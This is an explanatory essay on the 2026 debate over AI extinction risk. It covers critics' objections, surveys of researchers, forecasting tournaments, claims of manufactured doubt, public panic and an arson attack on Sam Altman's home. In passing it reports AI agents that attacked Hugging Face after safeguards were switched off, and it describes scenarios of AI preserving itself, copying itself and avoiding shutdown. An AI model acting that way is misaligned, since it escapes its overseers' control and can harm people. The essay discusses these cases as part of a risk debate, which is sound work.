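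Nobody can look up the right starting figure. Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awards the phrase a point. Ball says that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air". In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall compares the exercise to a late-night dorm conversation. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to low estimates and to the 1 in 1,000 above. When Hamiel accuses doomers of blowing up "incredibly minuscule probabilities", he is making an estimate too, and he shows no calculation for it.

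### Can anyone ignore a 0.5% chance?

Believing that the claim is probably false is not a good enough reason to ignore it. If a dam above a town had one chance in 200 of bursting this decade, engineers would promptly start work on it. The same chance of everyone alive dying amounts to about 41 million deaths on average. Gowers similarly calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

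The usual reply is that this reasoning can justify anything. If ten trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion saves 10,000 of them on average, and assuming a larger future population makes that number larger. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely you think it is that he has these powers, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

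The reply works against a risk of one in a billion, but engineers, insurers and surgeons deal with risks of one in 200 all the time, and a risk that large matters even without counting trillions of future people. Its size alone doesn't settle what to do. Halting AI would have downsides too, and Gowers gets the figure of eight million lives by supposing, for the sake of the calculation, that mathematicians can change the risk by 0.1%.

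A nurse with two children and a night shift who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% can reasonably leave the argument unexamined, because reading it would change almost nothing, but she is relying on someone else to read it. A government with thousands of officials or a newspaper with a technology desk can't use the same excuse.

### Which step do the critics reject?

Gowers offers a good way to tell dismissal from reasoned disagreement, which is to sort arguments into layers. The first layer holds the objections that occur to everyone, the second holds the standard answers, the third holds the replies to those answers, and so on. Gowers says his own objections came from the first layer until recently. In January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. This objection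 addresses a specific step in the argument, but Yudkowsky had been answering it for years. By this standard, the survey respondents who said AI would stay under human control had the beginnings of a case against MIRI's third step, but had not got as far as the standard answers to it.

Most public critics in 2026 go further than that, and they don't all reject the same step. Hamiel rejects the first, that AI will go far beyond human ability. He calls superintelligence speculative and says there is no evidence today for the rapid self-improvement that would produce it. Runaway self-improvement had not happened when he wrote, though AI systems were already doing a growing share of AI research.

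Pinker's objection to the first step is more theoretical. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", but gives reasons. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of humans. He adds that in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't fix such failures, but GPT-4 solved the problem easily. The missed forecast weakens Pinker's argument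 about the nature of intelligence, but not his point about experiment, because a very clever machine might still need years of laboratory work to make a weapon.

Other critics dispute the second step, that a capable system will behave as if it has goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, when a system can do one without the other. Google Maps predicts your journey time but can't drive the car. In Jacobin, Seymour says that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who ascribe goals to it are only describing regular patterns in its output. The thermostat is a poor example for his argument, because it still heats the house. The *Reason* objection is stronger against a chatbot than against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because companies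 had built those agents to act as well as predict.

Marcus concentrates on the fourth step. He expects superintelligence eventually, but he says that even if it wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human. He has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication", and he thinks the people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about war. Cegłowski had similarly argued that Stephen Hawking, though far more intelligent than any cat, could not have got an unwilling one into its carrier. MIRI usually answers that you can't predict Stockfish's chess moves but can still predict that it will beat you. However, chess players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board, and a machine could not count on either in a war. With their taxonomy, Critch and Tsimerman try to supply the scenarios Marcus asks for, but a list of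 possible routes doesn't show that any of them is likely. Marcus had summarized his own position as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" a year earlier, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

Ball is harder to classify. He says the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities, and he objects that interviewers treat people who build AI as authorities on everything it might do. Neither objection identifies a step in the argument that he disputes. But he does dispute the evidence from the Hugging Face incident. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and he adds that its operators could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, the incident shows that the company was careless, not that the machine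 was uncontrollable. That is a fair reading, but it isn't very reassuring, since MIRI's argument also assumes that companies will be careless. MIRI could also agree with Ball's sharpest complaint, which is that the CNN interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had after he explained how extinction might come about.

### Manufactured doubt and manufactured alarm

People can also dismiss a claim because somebody has paid to discredit it. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* that companies could promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about whether cigarettes cause cancer. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." This method can work even if the companies don't win the argument, because the public will usually accept delay while it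 thinks experts still disagree. Baum thought that most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, including the accusation that the warnings were a paid campaign. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

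The opposite accusation is that companies manufacture the alarm. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes AI companies as having made themselves the indispensable go-betweens who protect civilisation from its destroyer, a role that requires vast capital and very little regulation. Meanwhile, the discussion leaves out the warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm tracks. In another version, which Alexander describes in order to reject it, the companies want more regulation so that only a few large firms may build AI. A company could use fear to avoid regulation or to have it imposed on rivals, but critics should specify which they mean, because the evidence for each would be quite different.

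Tobacco's critics eventually proved their case with the industry's own files. Johnston relies instead on what his headline writer calls "various signs". An internal plan to frighten the public for profit would be strong evidence that the alarm about AI is manufactured, but the most revealing old document that Alexander found is a 2013 conversation in which Amodei already seems worried.

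## Why do AI experts disagree about extinction risk?

Well-known experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to almost 100%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner place Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, at the bottom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the top. A journalist can therefore find an expert to support almost any figure. Surveys of thousands of researchers should give a fairer picture, but two of the largest appear to contradict each other. The typical researcher in one survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, while only about 3% of researchers in the other named such an outcome as their greatest worry.

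### A 5% chance and a 3% share

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The average was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares, because some people gave very high figures, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more.

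The 3% figure that *Nature* reported in April 2026, in Elizabeth Gibney's article "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", came from a survey done almost two years earlier. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 people who had written AI papers, carried out in June and July 2024. It included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into about 50 categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk.

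Existential risk accounted for only about 3% of replies, but the shares for other worries were also small. The most common, malicious use, accounted for 10.6%. Bias accounted for 4.5% and environmental harm for 1.3%, and nobody would conclude from this that AI researchers don't care about bias. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0% of replies concerned the alignment and control of AI, 2.0% concerned advanced AI, and 1.0% concerned humans losing their power to act. Adding these categories to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some of the replies had little to do with catastrophe.

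The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually kills everyone and be certain that fake videos will distort the next election. She would write "5%" when asked for a probability and "fake videos" when asked for her greatest worry. If every researcher thought as she does, the median answer in one survey would be 5%, and nobody in the other would name extinction as their greatest worry.

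There is some evidence that many do think this way. Grace and colleagues also asked about half of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. They also summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

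### Do they mean 5%?

It is odd to believe there is a 5% chance of everyone dying yet worry more about fake videos. Researchers may not fully believe the numbers they give. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls the public behaviour of machine learning researchers "wildly out of step" with such high estimates. A commenter replied that the post was wrong to treat a survey answer as someone's considered belief.

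People may also write 5% when they mean something much smaller. In her *FAQ* replying to critics of the survey, Grace discusses an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when asked to answer in the form "1 in X". They had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answers that someone with a tiny probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer about rounding, but a millionfold change suggests that some people had no settled figure to round.

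The survey shows signs of the same problem. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment specifically from humans losing control of AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Respondents also expected machines to be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every job until 2116. The 5% median is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

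The respondents to both surveys may also have been unrepresentative. About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and analysed responses from about 4% of them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought Grace's results were biased towards alarm, and noted that her organisation, AI Impacts, had received money from funders who promote effective altruism. Grace has a strong reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

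### Do the sceptics know the argument?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that many experts doubt the danger because they haven't read about it. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Fewer than one in ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported his study.

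Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two sets. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some respondents held beliefs from both sets. Since 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

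The people who leaned towards the tool view knew less about safety research. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea behind MIRI's fourth step, that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. But 21% of 111 is only about 23 people, so the gap amounts to about three people's answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term thought that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

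Familiarity with instrumental convergence had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Even a strong correlation would not show that reading about the danger causes worry. Worried people may read more about it, or people may pick up both the worry and the vocabulary from friends in the safety community. People who know astrological terms are more likely to believe in astrology, but that does not make astrology true or its critics ignorant.

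Field tested the idea more directly by randomly giving respondents one of four passages to read, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None clearly changed their views, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so he could have missed anything but a large effect. Still, other studies also suggest that knowledge explains little of the disagreement. In Grace's survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people at the Harvard talk already knew about the argument and their estimates before the talk. Of the ten self-described experts there, two lowered their estimate afterwards and none raised it.

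### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament for 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. Long discussion did not bring the participants closer together, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly because they hadn't heard each other's reasons. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, individual estimates ranged from below one in a million to 37%, after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end.

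In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events that might change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. These were the two groups' median answers:

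| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

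An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments can explain at most part of that change. Half of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger. Yet each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

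After the discussion, the groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. They also found no event before 2030 that would settle much of their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

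Such failures are common and do not show that people are unusually stubborn about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* looked at scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. Only about 34% clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs.

### What forecasters have said since

Part of the basis for these estimates has since proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a check on the 2022 tournament, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. That counts against the sceptics' expectation of slow change, but it does not show that the AI experts are better forecasters in general. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well across all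 38 questions with known answers, which covered AI and other subjects.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May, found that superforecasters no longer expected human-level AI later than experts did. Assuming it arrives this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Events seem to have brought the groups closer together, which eight weeks of argument had failed to do. This fits what the sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues in 2023, that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. The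 experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

Experts who agree about how fast AI will progress may still disagree about extinction. The closest recent question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which a panel estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert's estimate was 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Combining these into a single figure would require the probability of each scenario. The panel has been asked about that too, but the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's report* criticises the question for making respondents choose between slow, moderate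 and rapid progress, with no option to answer "none of these".

### Which explanation fits best?

Part of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group and the sceptics were 405 years apart on when AI would displace humans, though they were much closer on whether it would do severe harm within 1,000 years. But timing can't explain the whole disagreement. The 2026 panel's risk estimate was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while the two groups' final estimates in 2023 differed about 170-fold.

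Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from what experts believed before they looked at the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Real experts are not perfectly rational, but the theorem is a reason to look at their starting points. Suppose a sceptic begins at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If both respond correctly, the sceptic rises to about 1% and the concerned expert to about 77%, so the same evidence widens the gap between them from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

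Experts' starting points depend on what they compare AI with. The sceptics in 2023 began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each side thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim and so bears the burden of proof, and no experiment can show which comparison is right.

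People with different assumptions also end up in different jobs. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5 on average, while people in industry rated it 3.57. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will rarely spend a career on it, so a survey of safety researchers is likely to find worry. People who are horrified by AI may likewise never join the companies that build it, which would make the rest of the field look calmer. A poll of the people who know the safety arguments best is therefore partly a poll of people already convinced by them, and there is no neutral group of experts to ask instead.

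Money and careers also give both sides a motive. People who build AI have reason to play the danger down, and people whose salaries depend on safety grants have reason to play it up. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes the familiar charge that doomsday talk serves technology firms too. But if employers' interests strongly influenced researchers, views in industry and academia should differ a great deal, and Karanam reports that the share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in both. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much. As for the funders, Open Philanthropy, which helped fund AI Impacts, also paid for the 2023 debate, in which the sceptics' views hardly changed. These findings don't rule out bias among individual executives, whose stakes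 are much larger than an ordinary researcher's.

### What should a layperson make of this?

"Experts say" is hard to interpret without knowing which experts were asked and what they were asked. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is well above the 2026 panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that most people would survive.

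Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem for a layperson, who has no good way to choose between averaging methods that give very different answers. The two groups' final estimates in 2023 were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while their geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%.

The disagreement is a reason not to be certain in either direction. Even sceptics who spent 80 hours on the question did not rule out the risk, and almost none of the experts in these surveys were sure of extinction. Experts who disagree about the risk can still agree about what to do. In Grace's survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. There was much less support for stopping. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat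 slower", and 39% something faster than the current speed.

People who give a low estimate can still consider the risk serious. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

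## Does alarm about AI turn into panic?

When Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Axios described an "online panic". People use the word "panic" for at least four things. Mass flight is a crowd running from danger with no thought for anyone else. Private distress is fear that disrupts someone's sleep, work or peace of mind. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Some critics of the extinction claim use the word to mean violence by a few frightened people. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

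### Crowds rarely panic

Sociologists began studying how people behave in disasters in the early 1950s, partly because the US government wanted to know what civilians would do in a nuclear attack. Enrico Quarantelli, who later co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, looked for panic among survivors and found very little. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he defined panic as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without thinking about others or the consequences.

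Lee Clarke, another sociologist, summed up five decades of this research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). People in floods, fires and earthquakes are often terrified, but they rarely lose control, and they usually help one another. Office workers leaving the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 mostly walked down the stairs in good order. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Norris Johnson, who studied the survivors' statements, found that most guests had stayed with the people they came with and remained civil.

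Even the best-known panic about the end of the world was mostly a newspaper exaggeration. In October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio play about a Martian invasion, and the press reported terror across America. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out in 2013 that when a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, only 2% of respondents were listening to the play. Some listeners were certainly frightened, but there is little evidence that many fled.

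Officials tend to expect panic anyway, and their expectation can do more harm than the public's fear. Clarke and Caron Chess discussed this "elite panic" in *Elites and Panic* (2008). After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, rumours of murder and mass looting spread, and the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looters while people were still waiting on their roofs. Many of the worst rumours were false. A government that hid bad news about an AI system to keep the public calm would be making the same mistake about how people behave.

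Most of this evidence comes from dangers that people could see and that were over within days, whereas AI risk is slow and invisible. Radioactive leaks are a closer comparison. In March 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. His advice covered about 3,500 people, but roughly 144,000 left. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and about 112,000 people went to be screened, of whom 249 were contaminated. Far more people reacted than were in danger, but driving to a relative's house or queuing for a test is reasonable when you can't tell whether you are in danger. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that an invisible threat frightens many people without making them lose control.

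According to Quarantelli, people stampede when they think they might be trapped and can see an exit closing. Sailors in a sunken submarine don't stampede, because they know there is no way out. This is another reason not to expect a stampede over AI, since there is no exit to run for if AI is going to kill everyone. Smaller rushes are still possible, for instance on a bank or a supermarket, where latecomers get nothing.

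### Is it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how the British press and courts reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in seaside towns in 1964. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later listed five signs of a moral panic: widespread concern, hostility towards a group that people blame, broad agreement that the threat is real, alarm out of proportion to the threat, and volatility, with the alarm flaring up and dying away.

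Alarm about AI has some of these signs. Concern is high, and people have somebody to blame, since about three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the alarm has not been volatile so far. General concern has barely changed in Pew's surveys since 2023, although the wave of attention in September 2026 may still fade.

Disproportion is the most important test of a moral panic, and nobody can establish it without first knowing how dangerous AI is. Cohen could compare the headlines about Clacton with the damage there, which came to a few hundred pounds. Someone could do the same for fears about data centres and electricity bills. There is no such figure for the risk of extinction from AI, so anyone who calls the extinction claim a moral panic is assuming the danger is small, which is what the dispute is about.

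### How many people are distressed?

In the autumn of 2026, therapists began telling reporters that clients were bringing up AI in their sessions. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects several of these accounts. Mark Wilkes called this anxiety "techistential dread" and described it as the vertigo of wondering whether a new advance will help or hurt people. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, said that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry.

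These accounts are good evidence that the distress exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Therapists see people who have already looked for help, Thompson works near the companies that build AI, and reporters look for therapists who have seen such clients. Coleman expects the number of these clients to rise exponentially, but a handful of interviews is too few to estimate a growth rate. Surveys by companies that sell therapy are also weak evidence, because the company picks the questions and gains customers if the answers are alarming.

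Therapists could be seeing a real change that a national poll would miss. If one in 200 American adults were losing sleep over AI, that would be about 1.3 million people, enough to account for many therapy appointments. But a poll of 1,000 adults would include only about five of them, too few to distinguish from noise.

Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure AI anxiety, but these were not designed to measure fear of extinction. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed in Taiwan, has 21 items in four groups: having to learn about AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and finding humanlike machines frightening. A person could get a high score by worrying only about retraining and losing work. A study that linked high scores to insomnia would therefore provide very little evidence of how the extinction claim affects people.

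Fear of losing a job and fear of extinction probably need different help. Someone worried about her job can save money, learn a new skill or apply elsewhere, and will find out within a few years whether she was right, but someone afraid of extinction has no comparable steps to take and no date after which he can relax. Fear of extinction may also be less common, since superintelligence ranked low among the worries in the Clearer Thinking study.

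Researchers have better data on distress about climate change, another subject that attracts sweeping claims. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Some of the 45% may have meant only a slight effect, but the survey did measure worry separately from harm to daily life. A pollster could ask the same two questions about AI, once about jobs and once about extinction.

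### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The fire burned the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI's sworn account, Villalobos (2026) accuses Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing the bomb at about 3:37 a.m. Villalobos says Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., struck the glass doors with a chair and told the security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

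Police arrested him there and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document in three parts. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the first part advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter for Altman to read if he survived.

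Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes petrol bombs. The state charges are more serious. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) lists two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and attempted arson. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

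His lawyers have focused on his mental health. In the Associated Press' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), his public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him. By a hearing on 8 July, she was describing his condition as acute psychosis, for which he was being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but the defence was not pursuing it at that point. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

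It is not certain that Moreno-Gama acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. Her call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him.

In an earlier scare, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a report that a man associated with the protest group Stop AI had threatened its employees. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post, reproduces statements from two protest groups. Stop AI said that it had found the man's home unlocked and empty, that he might be a danger to himself or others, and that it had alerted security staff at the major AI companies. It also said it knew of no specific threat. PauseAI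 US condemned violence and threats of violence.

### How the campaigners responded

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups condemned the April attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute also condemned it. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages in that time, none of which explicitly called for violence, and that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He attended no PauseAI events and had no role in the group. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine when the group bans someone, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

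He was more explicit in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurance company.

Altman said that criticism of AI came from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes", but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Local News Matters reported. PauseAI complained that a handful of other commentators went further and used the attack to make the whole movement look extremist. If officials came to see the movement that way and treated peaceful campaigners as a threat, this would be a form of elite panic.

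### Did talk of extinction cause it?

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he was plainly thinking about extinction. But belief in extinction can't fully explain violence, because The Argument's poll implies that more than 40 million American voters think AI will probably cause human extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

Such attacks are rare, but the warnings could still make them more likely. Suppose one person in 100 million would attack an AI executive anyway, and believing that AI threatens human extinction raises this to one in 10 million. Among 40 million believers, the expected number of attackers would then rise from 0.4 to 4. No survey of believers could detect an increase that small, though it would matter enormously to the victims.

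His reported psychosis suggests that the warnings may have affected whom he attacked rather than whether he attacked anyone. Psychotic delusions often draw on whatever is frightening people at the time, and in another decade he might have fixed on something else. The defence has an interest in this account. The FBI's Matt Cobo called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", which is compatible with psychosis because a person with delusions can still make plans, such as booking a hotel. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so the illness can't be the whole explanation either.

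Violence over technology is also much older than the extinction claim. The Luddites who murdered William Horsfall in 1812 were worried about their trade. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from GNET, a research network on extremism, traces modern anti-technology violence to Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who believed that the whole industrial system was beyond human control. It distinguishes extremists who want to destroy a technology, or all of industry, from those who use complaints about technology to support another cause. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), McCabe's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares anti-AI violence so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

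Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) put part of the blame on AI's promoters. They argue that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. People who hear that AI may kill them can still hope to stop it, unless they also believe AI companies' claims that it can't be stopped.

GNET also cites a study of American adults in which those who were more afraid of technology tended to be more supportive of political violence. This is a correlation, so the fear may not cause the support, and surveys can overstate support for violence. A poll in 2025 found that 24% of Americans thought violence was sometimes justified, but a respondent might choose that answer while thinking of the American Revolution. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from a research institute at Ohio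 State University, describes a survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions and found that far fewer respondents endorsed violence.

PauseAI argues that organised protest makes violence less likely, because without it frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. A survey described by PsyPost offers some indirect support. It found that anger was associated with support for political violence among people who felt that the political system did not respond to them. Campaigning could help if it makes such people feel heard. But Moreno-Gama had spent two years in a forum that offered him a peaceful way to act. He posted only 34 messages in that time, so he can hardly have been involved enough for it to restrain him.

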